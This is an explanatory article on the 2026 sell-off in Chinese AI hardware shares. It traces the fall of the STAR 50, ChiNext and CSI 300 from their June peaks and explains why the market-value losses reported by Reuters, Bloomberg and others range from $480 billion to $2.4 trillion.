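# Losses and market upheaval in China's AI sector in late 2026

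## The November 2026 report and the rally that came before

The STAR 50, the main gauge of Chinese AI hardware shares, fell 40 per cent between the start of July and late October 2026, with a loss of some $480 billion in market value, according to a Reuters analysis published in The Straits Times as *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). The index covers 50 large companies on Shanghai's technology board. The CSI 300, the mainland's broad blue-chip index, had fallen about 20 per cent from its June high, Reuters reported. ChiNext, the index of growth companies in Shenzhen, had lost 36 per cent by mid-October, according to Free Press Journal's *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value*.

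On 6 November the news magazine The Week summarised these events for general readers. *Why China's AI bubble is bursting* (Schwartz, 2026) described "billions in losses and a major market upheaval". It took the prices, the $480 billion figure and the warning that the crash was a bad sign for other markets from the Reuters analysis, first published on 26 October. The Financial Times supplied the view that China's "AI exuberance" may "already have come and gone", and part of an explanation. American firms mostly charge for access to models they keep private. Chinese laboratories more often give away open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, and charge for processing power. The resulting price competition raises doubts about whether revenue can pay for ever more powerful models.

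The $480 billion that Schwartz took from Reuters is a fall in market value, which is a company's share price times the number of its shares. If a company has a billion shares and the price drops from 100 yuan to 60, its market value drops from 100 billion yuan to 60 billion, but its factories, orders and bank balance do not change. Its shareholders are poorer, on paper if they keep their shares and in cash if they sell for less than they paid. An operating loss occurs when a company's running costs exceed its revenue, and a company can have one for years while its share price rises. The phrases "big bet" and "billions in losses" could wrongly suggest that the $480 billion is money that AI companies lost in business, or that the Chinese state spent and failed to get back.

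### The markets and the four indexes

Most large public companies in mainland China list their shares in Shanghai or Shenzhen. These are called A-shares, while shares that Chinese companies list in Hong Kong are called H-shares. Some companies have both. Small investors dominate trading on the mainland. Foreigners own a modest part of the market, though it was growing before the fall. Their A-share holdings passed 4 trillion yuan ($588 billion) in the first half of 2026, a record, according to Global Times' *Foreign investors' holdings of Chinese A-shares hit record high* (2026). Some of that money comes through a trading link with Hong Kong, and some through funds sold in investors' home countries, such as South Korea.

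The Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges each have a separate board for younger technology companies. Shanghai's is the STAR Market, which opened in 2019 for high-tech firms and what the government calls strategic emerging industries. Shenzhen's is ChiNext, which accounted for about $2.6 trillion of the $6.5 trillion total in the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's monthly bulletin for March 2026.

The STAR 50 tracks the largest and most heavily traded companies on the Shanghai board. After five of its fifty members were replaced in September 2026, the companies in the index had a combined market value of 5.9 trillion yuan (about $870 billion), according to Securities Times' *STAR 50 Set for a Material Adjustment, Effective from September 14* (2026). Its contents suggest that it is closer to a chip index than to the index of AI leaders that news reports often describe. Thairath Online's *Unveiling the ChinaAMC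 STAR 50 ETF Portfolio* (2026) lists the ten largest holdings, as of 30 June, of a fund that copies the index. All ten are semiconductor companies, and together they made up 62 per cent of the fund. The largest was Cambricon, which designs AI processors, at 9.3 per cent, followed by Montage Technology (memory interface chips), AMEC (chipmaking machines), Hygon (data-centre processors) and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

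None of those ten companies develops AI models or is an internet company. This matters for reading The Week, because the Financial Times' point about open-weight models and price competition concerns the laboratories that build models, while the 40 per cent fall is mostly in the shares of companies that make chips or chipmaking equipment. The two may well be connected, since laboratories that cannot earn money will in time buy fewer chips, but the index figure alone does not show that they are.

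CXMT, the memory-chip maker whose shares began trading on the STAR Market on 27 July, was not among the five companies added to the STAR 50 in September, so the index does not reflect changes in its share price. At its debut, CXMT was worth about $489 billion, more than half the later total value of the STAR 50 companies.

ChiNext is the name of the Shenzhen board and the usual short name for its index. The index holds 100 large, heavily traded companies from the board, according to the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's *SZSE Optimizes the ChiNext Index Compilation Scheme* (2025). Strategic emerging industries make up 93 per cent of its weight, by the exchange's own figures. Battery and optical-module companies affect its movements most. The most important battery company is CATL, the world's largest maker of batteries for electric cars. Optical modules turn electrical signals into light so that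 servers in a data centre can exchange data at high speed. Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink Technology make these modules, and much of their business depends on American data centres.

The CSI 300 covers the 300 most valuable companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, including banks, drinks makers and insurers. A company's weight depends on the market value of its freely tradable shares, so when AI shares rise faster than the rest, they automatically take up more of the index. At one point in the rally, Zhongji Innolight became the largest member, at 5 per cent, the South China Morning Post reported. CATL had 4.1 per cent, the liquor company Kweichow Moutai 3 per cent and Eoptolink 2.8 per cent.

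The internet companies are listed in Hong Kong. The Hang Seng Tech Index, launched in 2020, holds the 30 largest technology companies in that market, including Tencent and Alibaba, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong stock exchange to get new tech index*. Hong Kong's technology shares mostly missed the spring rally, so this index alone gives a rather different picture of 2026.

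Analysts call a fall from an earlier high a drawdown, measure it in per cent, and by convention call a drawdown of 20 per cent or more a bear market. On the October figures, the STAR 50 and ChiNext were far past that threshold, and the CSI 300 was roughly at it. A share that falls 40 per cent must rise 67 per cent to recover, and one that falls by half must double. By late November the STAR 50 was nearer the second case. At midday on the 27th it stood at 1,221.79, according to EconoTimes' *China Growth Shares Advance as Shanghai Composite Moves Above 3,600* (2026). Caixin's *Global Tech Rout Erases Gains in China’s AI Stocks, Jolts Mutual Funds* (2026) gives the peak as 2,255.25, so the drawdown was 46 per cent. A surge that afternoon took the day's gain past 12 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Chine : l'indice composite STAR bondit de 12%* (2026). This reduced the drawdown to about 42 per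 cent. The rally had also included single-day moves of that size.

### From stimulus promises to the peak

The rally had run for two years when it broke. It began in the autumn of 2024, when the government promised economic stimulus and share prices soared. AI became its main theme in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that was cheap to run. Over roughly the next year, Chinese AI shares rose by 50 per cent on average and 103 AI companies listed in Hong Kong or on the mainland, according to Goldman Sachs research that Deep News' *Goldman Sachs' In-Depth Analysis* summarised in early 2026. The bank estimated that the technology sector's market value had grown by more than $3 trillion.

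Growth companies outperformed the rest of the market from early on. By 25 September 2025, ChiNext had gained 51 per cent that year, against 17 per cent for the CSI 300, according to iTiger's *CATL Market Cap Surpasses Kweichow Moutai as Top Weighted Stock*. CATL, a battery maker, had just overtaken in market value the liquor company Moutai, which Chinese investors had for years treated as the safe choice. Some months later Innolight, a maker of data-centre parts little known outside the industry, passed CATL to head the CSI 300.

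One setback came in October 2025, when the MSCI China Index, a measure that international funds use, fell almost 5 per cent from its high after Washington threatened a new 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Zhang reported that Goldman's strategists still expected Chinese shares to rise by about 30 per cent by the end of 2027, partly because households would move more of their wealth into the market. China Daily's *China's annual A-share trading turnover hits historic high* (2025) reported that in December the investment office of the Swiss bank UBS called valuations reasonable and noted that Chinese shares were still cheaper than those of global peers. This view was defensible at the time for the Chinese market as a whole.

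The authorities also encouraged savers to buy shares, partly to fund the AI boom. AI companies tend to prefer selling shares over borrowing, because borrowing abroad costs them more, so they benefited from having more willing buyers. The authorities said they wanted a "slow bull", a market that rises steadily without booms and busts. In January 2026 Goldman estimated that shifts in domestic savings and other assets could bring 3 trillion yuan into shares, according to investingLive (2026). The bank also expected profits to drive that year's returns more than rising valuations would.

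Technology shares slipped for several weeks early in 2026, in part because investors had grown wary of the AI boom, as Semafor's *‘HALO’ trade comes for China* (2026) noted on 11 March. It seemed for a while that the enthusiasm might fade without a crash. The rally was steepest between April and June, when the STAR 50 rose about 75 per cent and beat even South Korea's Kospi, which had its own boom in memory chips. On 6 May, the first trading day after a five-day holiday, the index rose as much as 9 per cent and reached a record. Hygon was up 20 per cent at one stage. Global Times' *China's tech-heavy STAR 50 Index hits a new record high* (2026) credited strong results from chip, AI and battery companies.

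Strong results contributed to the rally, but they can hardly account for a rise of about 75% in three months. By the end of June the STAR 50 traded at more than 80 times the profits analysts expected from its members, so investors were paying a great deal for growth that had not yet happened. Goldman's January forecast that profits would drive the market that year looks wrong for this part of it, at least in the second quarter.

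A 75 per cent rise followed by a 40 per cent fall leaves an index 5 per cent above its starting point. In mid-October the STAR 50 was therefore roughly back where it had been at the end of March, and much of the market value that "vaporised" had existed for only a few months. Someone who bought in 2024 and held could well still have been ahead, but the many people who bought in May and June were much worse off.

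Yicai calculated in *Chinese Equity Market Turnover Doubles in First Half on Tech Stocks* (2026) that mainland turnover, the total value of shares traded, reached 317.5 trillion yuan in the first half of 2026, 96 per cent more than a year earlier. This figure overstates how much new money came in, because it includes funds and high-frequency traders buying and selling the same shares many times. Of the 20 most traded shares, 19 were technology companies and 16 belonged to the supply chain for AI computing. Trading in those 19 rose 367 per cent. Turnover in Innolight alone was 2.83 trillion yuan, ten times the figure for Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, one of the largest banks in the world. A fund manager in Shanghai told Yicai that the firm now held few internal meetings about consumer or property companies. The manager said there was nothing wrong with such businesses, but "the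 market no longer focuses on them".

In those six months of 2026, the rally had become narrow, limited to mainland hardware rather than Chinese technology shares in general. ChiNext rose 36 per cent, while the Shanghai Composite, which covers the whole Shanghai exchange, including its banks and state companies, rose 3.2 per cent. In Hong Kong, a gauge of 100 technology companies, broader than the Hang Seng Tech Index, fell 18 per cent, according to a factsheet from the exchange operator, HKEX (2026).

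Banks kept encouraging investors until the market peaked, which accounts date to 30 June or early July. On 9 July the STAR 50 jumped more than 8 per cent, partly because a Goldman report advised investors to move money from Korean AI shares into Chinese ones. Caixin's *Business Brief (July 10)* (2026) gave the bank's reasons as state support, global demand and the movement of capital itself. The last reason is circular, since it amounts to recommending the shares because people are buying them. Three weeks later the STAR 50 was 30 per cent below its peak.

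### Why a fall in AI shares became a fall in the market

Goldman calculated that AI shares made up 42 per cent of the market value of Chinese companies across A-shares and H-shares, and 57 per cent of turnover. Reuters cited both figures in October to explain why few investors had escaped losses.

How much these figures mean depends on what counts as an AI share, and Goldman's definitions can be broad. In its early-2026 research, the bank found some AI-related revenue at more than 3,000 listed Chinese companies, worth about $10 trillion combined, and judged about half of that value to be directly tied to AI. Software companies drew 84 per cent of their revenue from AI-linked businesses, electronics manufacturers 60 per cent, and mining companies less than 5 per cent. The 42 per cent share surely includes many companies that also do other things, but its order of magnitude is hard to dispute,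 and Yicai's trading data support it.

If AI shares make up 42 per cent of a market and fall by 40 per cent while every other share stays flat, the whole market falls by about 17 per cent. The CSI 300 fell by about 20 per cent. The comparison is loose, because Goldman's figure includes Hong Kong and the CSI 300 does not, but it suggests that most of the decline in the broad index could have come from AI shares alone. Innolight and Eoptolink, which together made up 7.8 per cent of the CSI 300 on the weights in the South China Morning Post, each lost roughly 60 per cent from their highs, enough to take between four and five percentage points off the index.

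If AI shares made up 42 per cent of the value and 57 per cent of the trading, they were changing hands almost twice as fast as the rest. Rapid trading near a peak means that many holders bought recently at high prices, so a fall puts them into loss almost at once. They are less able to wait than investors with two years of gains, particularly if they bought with borrowed money.

Index funds spread the losses beyond AI stocks. An investor who bought a plain CSI 300 fund to avoid AI still owned more Innolight than Moutai when Innolight had the largest weight in the index. When investors withdraw money from such a fund, it sells some of everything it owns, including banks and drinks makers. Other industries could do little to offset the fall because the rally had drawn money away from them. Leo Wang, a partner at the Beijing firm Qianchuang Capital, told Reuters that too much emphasis on the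 weight of technology companies in the major indexes had created "a severe bubble in certain sectors and a serious drain on others".

Investors' losses depended largely on which index, and so which industries, they owned. At midday on 27 November ChiNext was 48 per cent below its level at the end of June. The Shanghai Composite, which is weighted more heavily towards banks and older state companies, was down about 12 per cent. Some of the money leaving AI shares had gone into defensive ones.

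## When the fall began and how it proceeded

Chinese AI shares began to fall at different times. Shares in internet companies listed in Hong Kong fell throughout the first half of 2026, while those of mainland chip and optical-module makers rose until the last day of June. The dates matter because the size of a fall depends on the high it is measured from, and any proposed cause must have come before the fall.

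### The peak of each index

The Hang Seng Tech Index fell 19 per cent between January and June, according to *Hong Kong shares drop 11% in first half on Fed pivot* (Zhang, 2026). The mainland's CSI 300 rose 7.6 per cent in the same six months. Hong Kong's technology shares therefore did not peak in June, and had already been falling for months when the mainland crash began.

Press accounts measure the STAR 50's 40 per cent fall from different starting points. Chang (2026), in *China AI stock bubble bursts as STAR 50 plunges 40%*, measures it from a "June peak". Tiarsmith (2026), in *Investors Who Piled Into China's AI Boom Just Watched About $480 Billion*, measures it from a "July high", attributing that high to Reuters. Free Press Journal gives the starting date as 30 June.

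On 1 July the index fell 2.48 per cent to 2,153.04, according to 金融界's *A股收评* (2026), a daily market report from a Chinese financial news site, so it must have closed at about 2,208 on 30 June. On 2 July it fell another 7.7 per cent to 1,987.29, bringing the loss over the two sessions to 10 per cent.

The only other plausible date for the peak is 9 July, when the index jumped more than 8 per cent. It closed at 2,065 on Friday 10 July, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's weekly bulletin of market data, *沪市市场运行情况例行发布* (2026). To have closed above 2,208 on the Thursday, it would have had to fall at least 6.5 per cent on the Friday. The peak cannot have come in the middle of the month, because Zhang's *Chinese AI stock trade remains intact despite 10% correction, Fed jitters* (2026) had already reported a decline of more than 10 per cent over two weeks by 15 July.

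The "July high" is probably correct, though. Caixin's peak of 2,255.25 is about 2 per cent above the 30 June close, so it looks like a high reached during a trading day. 金融界's *ETF收评* (2026) describes the STAR 50 as rising and then falling back on 1 July, and a 2 per cent rise that morning would have taken it to Caixin's figure. If so, the highest close came in June and the highest price in July. The index could also have touched 2,255 during trading on 30 June. The choice of peak makes little difference, since a 40 per cent fall ends at 1,325 from the close and at 1,353 from Caixin's figure.

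The steepness of the final climb matters more than the exact day of the peak. By the Shanghai Stock Exchange's figures, the STAR 50 rose from 1,256 on 3 April to 1,751 on 29 May, then slipped to 1,663 by 12 June. Over the next two and a half weeks it rose by a third, which accounted for more than half of the points it gained in the quarter. Because the index traded near 2,200 for relatively few days, a drawdown measured from the peak overstates what a typical buyer that spring lost.

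The CSI 300 seems to have started falling a little earlier. Its June high was 5,059, according to *What’s going on in China?* (2026), an article on the market's losing streak. It closed on 30 June at 4,979.43, according to Cai, Gao and Wang (2026) in *上半年收官，科创50强势领跑*, a daily note from the broker Huatai Futures. The high probably came before the sell-off of 26 June, from which the index had not fully recovered by the end of the month.

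ChiNext rose 2.99 per cent on 30 June to close at 4,342.71, according to the same note. It fell to 4,260.72 on 1 July and 4,017.27 on 2 July. The decline began at the same time as the STAR 50's, although ChiNext may have closed slightly higher earlier in June.

The Shanghai Composite had no pronounced peak. It stood at 4,069 at the end of May and 4,094 at the end of June, and it rose to 4,112 on 1 July while the STAR 50 was falling. Some accounts, including *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026), measure the crash from May. That makes some sense for the market as a whole, because the combined value of companies on Shanghai's main board, which excludes the STAR Market, fell from 54.0 trillion yuan on 29 May to 53.5 trillion on 12 June. Older industries were thus already slipping before AI hardware had its best weeks.

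The main dates and levels from then on were as follows.

| Date (2026) | Level | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | STAR 50 2,208; ChiNext 4,343; CSI 300 4,979 | Highest close of the STAR 50 |
| 2 July | STAR 50 1,987; ChiNext 4,017 | First large drop |
| 17 July | STAR 50 1,715 | STAR 50 down 17 per cent in a week |
| 31 July | STAR 50 1,636 | End of the CSI 300's worst month since January 2016 |
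| 7 August | STAR 50 1,744 | Partial recovery |
| 24 August | ChiNext 3,432; CSI 300 4,563 | Renewed selling after 19 August |
| 28 September | ChiNext 3,140; CSI 300 4,341 | First trading day after the week of the US-China summit |
| 22 October | CSI 300 4,036 | CSI 300 enters a bear market |
| 6 November | Shanghai Composite 3,649 | Global sell-off in AI shares |
| 27 November | STAR 50 1,222 at midday | STAR 50 gains 12 per cent by the afternoon |
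| 4 December | Shanghai Composite 3,619 | Optical-module shares drop again |

### Late June and July

The fall in Chinese shares on Friday 26 June was a warning. By midday the STAR 50 had lost 2.6 per cent, the CSI 300 2.8 per cent and the Hang Seng Tech Index almost 4 per cent, according to *Hang Seng Index heads for worst week in over a year* (Zhang, 2026). The ChiNext 50, a narrower index of the Shenzhen board, was down 4.2 per cent. The losses were regional and were worse in South Korea, where the Kospi fell as much as 9 per cent and trading stopped for 20 minutes.

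Mainland technology shares recovered from this within two sessions. Cai, Gao and Wang calculated that the STAR 50 had gained 64.3 per cent in the half-year by the close on Tuesday 30 June, more than the other main indexes at home or abroad. In their note dated 1 July, the day the fall began, they expected money to keep flowing into fast-growing companies and said these companies might lead a breakthrough in the second half of the year.

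At first, the crash looked like investors moving money from one industry to another, with the total barely changed. On 1 July more than 4,300 mainland shares rose, and brokers, insurers and drug makers did especially well. One fund that holds drug developers listed on the STAR Market gained 6.78 per cent. The losses were in computing, where Cambricon and the graphics-chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX each fell more than 5 per cent.

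The selling was much heavier on 2 July. 金融界 reported that it followed a 6 per cent overnight drop in American chip shares. ChiNext lost 5.71 per cent and the Shanghai Composite 2.03 per cent, and more than 3,100 shares fell across the mainland. Naura, a chip equipment maker, fell by the daily limit, the most that exchange rules allow in one session. Gold miners, drug companies and some robot makers still rose.

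The STAR 50 then gained 4.52 per cent in the five days to 10 July, helped by the jump on the 9th. This gave the investors whom Zhang interviewed the next week some reason to be calm. Fund managers and analysts described the decline as a blip. Chen Ping, who manages money at HSBC Jintrust Fund in Shanghai, still liked AI and semiconductor shares and thought spending on AI equipment could grow by about 50 per cent a year until 2030.

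The article appeared on Wednesday 15 July. Between 10 and 17 July the STAR 50 lost 16.93 per cent and ended at 1,715, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. This put it in a bear market, 22 per cent below the highest close it had reached thirteen trading days earlier. This time other industries fell too, and the Shanghai Composite lost 5.81 per cent in the same week to close at 3,764, its lowest weekly close of the summer.

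The index rose about 4 per cent in the following week, to roughly 1,787, before the next fall on Thursday 30 July. The STAR 50 fell more than 6 per cent that day to its lowest since late April, and several chip companies lost 14 per cent or more, according to 中财网's *半导体芯片股重挫超14% 资金轮动消费地产板块* (2026). Innolight dropped more than 15 per cent, and the CSI 300 lost over 2 per cent. Yet shares of companies that sell everyday consumer goods gained 2.8 per cent on average. 每日经济新闻's *科创50指数半日跌超6%* (2026) reported that Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and China Construction Bank reached record highs that morning.

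In July's first sell-off, in the week to 17 July, investors sold nearly everything. In the second, in the last week of the month, the STAR 50 lost 8.46 per cent while the Shanghai Composite gained 0.47 per cent, which is consistent with investors leaving technology but staying in the market.

The STAR 50 fell 26 per cent over July, from 2,208 to 1,636. The CSI 300 was down nearly 10 per cent for the month by the 30th, its worst showing since January 2016. The STAR 50 had lost its June spike and a little more, but it kept much of its spring rally and was still 30 per cent above its level in early April.

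### A pause in August, and the autumn decline

Technology shares rose in the first week of August. The STAR 50 gained 6.61 per cent and closed at 1,744 on the 7th, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. The CSI 300 recovered a larger share of its July loss, regaining about half by 17 August, when it closed at 4,741.10. ChiNext was at 3,740.16, still 14 per cent below its level at the end of June.

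The recovery ended on Wednesday 19 August, when the STAR 50 fell 6.9 per cent and the CSI 300 fell 2.9 per cent after disappointing company results, according to China Economic Review's weekly *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026). Net gains over the other four sessions limited the STAR 50's loss for the week to 3.73 per cent, and it closed at 1,654. On Monday 24 August it fell a further 3.1 per cent or so. ChiNext fell 3.2 per cent that day to 3,431.89, which took its loss over a week to 8.2 per cent. Investors were still trading more than 2 trillion yuan of shares a day, and some of the money went into gold, coal, farming and financial companies.

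The STAR 50's fall paused in August. The index closed at 1,662 on 28 August, slightly above its level at the end of July and one point below its level on 12 June. Its companies were still expensive. The exchange put their trailing price-earnings ratio at 104.7, based on the previous year's profits and excluding loss-making companies, compared with 62.3 in early April, before most of the rally. A fall of a quarter had erased the gains of late June, but prices were still far above ordinary levels, which left room for a long decline in the autumn.

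Hong Kong's main benchmark, the Hang Seng Index, rose 13 per cent over the two months in which the STAR 50 lost more than a quarter of its value. The Hang Seng went from 22,538.65 at midday on 26 June to 25,517.33 at the close on 24 August, and in late September, after some losses, it was still 9 per cent above the June figure. This makes it unlikely that investors were abandoning China in general. In the first half of the year they had preferred mainland hardware to Hong Kong's banks and internet platforms, and over the summer they reversed that preference.

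The next sharp drop came after a summit between the United States and China in late September, which brought limited tariff relief and no breakthrough on technology. On Monday 28 September, ChiNext fell 4.53 per cent to 3,139.82 and the STAR 50 fell 4.06 per cent, China Economic Review reported. The CSI 300 lost 2.22 per cent to close at 4,340.76. ChiNext was now 28 per cent below its end-June level, and half of that loss had come since mid-August. The Hang Seng Index rose 0.54 per cent that day. The Hang Seng Tech Index was weaker and closed at 4,296.00, down about 2.9 per cent over the week.

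### Twelve losing weeks

By mid-October the CSI 300 had fallen for ten weeks in a row, according to Reuters figures that China Economic Review cited, so the run began in about the second week of August, just after the partial recovery. The index closed at 4,275.68 on 13 October and at 4,174.53 on Monday 19 October. *What's going on in China?* described the run, then about to reach eleven weeks, as the longest in the market's history. By then the STAR 50 had lost all its gains for the year.

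*China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* reported that the CSI 300 entered a bear market on 22 October. The index stood at 4,036, which was 20.2 per cent below its June high of 5,059. Measured from the close of 30 June, the starting point for many half-year comparisons, the fall was 19 per cent, just short of the usual 20 per cent threshold for a bear market. The label has no effect on the exchange's rules, but it brought headlines to a decline that had been going on quietly for two months.

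About two thirds of the STAR 50's fall between the end of June and mid-October, measured in points, took place in July. The CSI 300 fell mostly later. It lost 15 per cent between 17 August and 22 October, roughly 1.5 per cent a week, compared with nearly 10 per cent in July. ChiNext followed the later pattern, and was down 14 per cent by mid-August and 36 per cent by mid-October. Explanations that fit the sudden break in chip shares in July, such as profit-taking after an extreme rally, may therefore explain less of the fall in other shares in the autumn.

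### November and early December

By the end of October the CSI 300 had fallen for twelve weeks in a row. In the first week of November it was heading for its first weekly rise since the summer when American technology shares slumped. The Nasdaq fell 5.6 per cent, its worst day in 19 months, and the selling reached Asia on Friday 6 November. At midday the CSI 300 was down 1.5 per cent but still on course for a weekly gain. According to International Business Times' *Shanghai Composite Falls 1.1% as Global AI Rout Hits China Tech* (2026), the STAR 50 dropped as much as 5 per cent before recovering some of the loss. The Shanghai Composite closed 1.10 per cent lower at 3,649.18.

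In Hong Kong the Hang Seng Index fell about 1 per cent that day, but a gauge of the city's AI companies fell 4 per cent. The Hong Kong market had rallied the day before as investors moved out of AI hardware and into internet platforms. Mainland shares, helped by state support, fell much less than Japanese and other Asian chip makers. In early July, by contrast, the STAR 50 had fallen 7.7 per cent after a 6 per cent fall in American chip shares. The index was then close to its peak. By November it had already lost about 40 per cent, and fewer of its holders probably had large gains left to protect.

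Shares reached their low after mid-October. At midday on 27 November the STAR 50 was roughly 8 per cent below its mid-October level, even though growth shares were rising that morning. ChiNext had lost nearly another fifth of its value in six weeks. The Shanghai Composite had slipped under 3,600 and was just climbing back above it. The STAR 50 surged that afternoon, the same Friday that the State Council, China's cabinet, called for more state-backed buying of shares.

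The lift was fading a week later. On Friday 4 December the Shanghai Composite fell 1.24 per cent to 3,618.69 as investors waited for two meetings at which Chinese leaders were to set economic policy for 2027, according to *ภาวะตลาดหุ้นจีน* from the Thai news service RYT9. Innolight lost 9.12 per cent and its rival Eoptolink 8.24 per cent, while Cambricon and SMIC each lost less than 3 per cent. The day's fall left the Composite 12 per cent below its 30 June close and less than 1 per cent below its 6 November close.

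## How much market value was lost

Published totals for the market value lost in the crash range from $480 billion to $2.4 trillion, mostly because they include different shares and start from different dates.

### What each total counts

The Reuters figure of $480 billion is the smallest because it covers only the fifty companies in the STAR 50, from the start of July to late October. If a 40 per cent fall removed $480 billion, those companies were worth about $1.2 trillion beforehand and $720 billion afterwards. A Securities Times figure of about $870 billion for the index's companies in September supports this estimate. The STAR 50 fell by a quarter between its 30 June close and the end of August, which would have reduced $1.2 trillion to about $900 billion. The change of five members could explain the small difference between that and the Securities Times figure.

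Bloomberg reported on 22 November that companies in three technology indexes had lost $1.7 trillion in market value since the end of June, according to the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية's *أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي الصينية تخسر 1.7 تريليون دولار مع انحسار طفرة عالمية* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Bubble Has Burst*, identifies them as the STAR 50, ChiNext and the Hang Seng Tech Index. The 22nd was a Sunday, so the latest prices in the total are from Friday 20 November. The STAR 50 was probably 40 to 45 per cent below its June close by then, which would make its part of the loss about $500 billion. The other $1.2 trillion came from ChiNext and the internet companies in Hong Kong. The $480 billion figure is therefore less than a third of the loss in technology shares.

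South Korean media reported the loss as 2,300 trillion won, for instance in 이데일리's *中 기술주 시총 2300조원 증발…6월 말 이후 창업판 49%↓* (2026). *中 기술주 지수 시총, 2300조 증발"…창업판 지수 6월 대비 49% 하락* (안, 2026) makes clear that this is the Bloomberg total converted into won.

The $2.4 trillion estimate is also Bloomberg's, from a month earlier. It covers losses across all mainland-listed shares, including banks, insurers and drinks makers, from a high in May to about 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Estimates $2.4 Trillion Loss in China’s Mainland Share-Market Value* (2026). The exchanges' figures from the spring suggest that the mainland market was worth a little over $15 trillion, so the loss was about 15 per cent. A Free Press Journal headline wrongly applied the STAR 50's 40 per cent fall to "China's Equity Market" as a whole.

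The $2.4 trillion is not a measure of what AI shares lost. Bloomberg linked the decline to weak demand within China as well as to doubts about AI spending. Readers could easily miss this distinction because *Chinese markets lose trillions*, a Guardian report (Reed, 2026), gives the figure directly between the STAR 50's 40 per cent fall and Goldman's estimate of AI shares' weight in the market.

The fourth figure, $1.75 trillion, is harder to trace. *What’s going on in China?* gives it as the total loss "since June", without a source or a list of shares. The sentence before it describes the CSI 300's fall from 5,059 to 4,036. EconoTimes' *China’s CSI 300 Enters Bear Market After 20.2% Drop From June Peak* (2026) dates that fall from the close on 22 June to the close on 22 October. If a 20.2 per cent fall removed $1.75 trillion, the companies were worth about $8.7 trillion at the start. That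 is a little over half of the mainland market, which is plausible for its 300 largest companies. The figure could instead cover all mainland shares from some date in June. In either case, it measures the broad market, and its closeness to Bloomberg's $1.7 trillion is a coincidence.

| Total | Published by | Shares counted | Period (2026) | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $480 billion | Reuters | STAR 50 | Start of July to late October | 40 |
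| $1.7 trillion | Bloomberg, in الاقتصادية | STAR 50, ChiNext and Hang Seng Tech | End of June to 20 November | STAR 50 40 to 45 (estimate); ChiNext 49; Hang Seng Tech about 23 (estimate) |
| $1.75 trillion | *What’s going on in China?* | Unstated, probably the CSI 300 | June to about 22 October | 20, if it is the CSI 300 |
| $2.4 trillion | Bloomberg, in EconoTimes | All mainland shares | May high to about 22 October | About 15 (estimate) |

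At the end of October, *China Stock Market Crash Wipes Out ₹329 Lakh Crore* (Yadav, 2026) linked an even larger loss, 329 trillion rupees (well over $3 trillion), to the CSI 300's twelve losing weeks. Bloomberg's estimate for the entire mainland market was then only about a week old. The CSI 300 cannot have closed more than 3.4 per cent lower between the two reports, because its close of 3,898 on 25 November was its lowest since June 2025. Even a fall of that size would add less than $500 billion to Bloomberg's total. The rupee figure may include Hong Kong or start from an earlier date, but without a definition it is of little use.

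### Why the totals cannot be added

Adding the four dollar totals gives $6.3 trillion, but that sum is meaningless because it counts some companies four times. A fall in Cambricon's value, for example, counts toward both the $480 billion and the $1.7 trillion because the company is in the STAR 50, and toward the $2.4 trillion because its shares trade on the mainland. If the $1.75 trillion covers the CSI 300, most of it is also included in the $2.4 trillion. Bloomberg's larger estimate, the $2.4 trillion, covers only mainland shares, so the main loss it leaves out is the Hong Kong part of the $1.7 trillion.

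The $2.4 trillion loss is counted from May and the STAR 50's $480 billion loss from June, so subtracting one from the other does not give the loss in other shares. The index rose from 1,751 on 29 May to 2,208 on 30 June. Measured from the May level, it had fallen 24 per cent by late October, a loss of about $230 billion on the same valuation. The other $250 billion or so was gained in June and lost again by the autumn, so a count that begins in May leaves it out. On this estimate, the STAR 50 companies account for about a tenth of the $2.4 trillion. Using the $480 billion figure would double that share to a fifth.

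New listings can make a market-wide loss look smaller, because a newly listed company's entire value is added to the market's total without making existing shareholders any richer. CXMT alone was worth about $489 billion at its debut in July. If Bloomberg subtracted the market's October value from its May value without adjusting for new listings, CXMT's listing offset part of the decline, and people who already owned shares in May lost more than $2.4 trillion. Bloomberg may have made that adjustment. The STAR 50 and ChiNext totals are less affected because each index has a fixed number of members, though the members change.

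The $1.7 trillion figure is the most useful of the four for the technology sector as a whole, because it covers both hardware and internet companies, has a clear start date and runs well into November. But it only approximates the loss in AI shares. ChiNext includes the battery maker CATL, the Hang Seng Tech Index includes the food-delivery company Meituan, and the STAR 50 did not include CXMT. A company with shares in both Shanghai and Hong Kong, such as SMIC, could also count twice if Bloomberg used its full value in each index.

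### The percentages and their starting points

By 22 November, ChiNext was 49 per cent below its end-June level but 31 per cent down for the year, because it had gained 36 per cent in the first half. An investment of 100 yuan in the index in January would have been worth 136 yuan at the end of June and about 69 yuan in November.

The full-year figure for the Hang Seng Tech Index, by contrast, overstates its fall since June. Faisal reported that the index was down 38 per cent for 2026 in late November, its worst annual fall on record. But 19 points of that fall came between January and June, while mainland technology shares were rising. From the end of June the index fell about 23 per cent, roughly half as much as ChiNext. The decline was also speeding up. Bloomberg had put the loss for the year at 31 per cent in late October, so the index lost another tenth of its value in about a month.

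Faisal cites the 38 per cent alongside the $1.7 trillion and says the loss wiped out a first-half rally. That is true of the mainland indexes, but Hong Kong had no such rally. *China misses out on AI boom* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba had already fallen more than 29 per cent by 30 June, a loss of $337 billion. The $1.7 trillion excludes that loss because it counts only from the day the article appeared. Since the periods do not overlap, adding the two gives about $2 trillion, but that total would include the internet companies' first-half losses and leave out the chip makers' gains.

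The STAR 50's rise of 75 per cent between April and June implies that its companies, worth $1.2 trillion at the peak, had been worth about $690 billion at the end of March. The rally added about $510 billion in three months. The fall to late October removed $480 billion of that, leaving the companies worth about 5 per cent more than before the rally. These figures are rough because issuing new shares also changes a company's market value.

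After losing 49 per cent, ChiNext would need to rise 96 per cent to return to its June level. The STAR 50, which fell 40 per cent, would need to rise 67 per cent to do the same. The Hang Seng Tech Index would need to rise 61 per cent to return to its level at the start of the year.

### Who bears the loss

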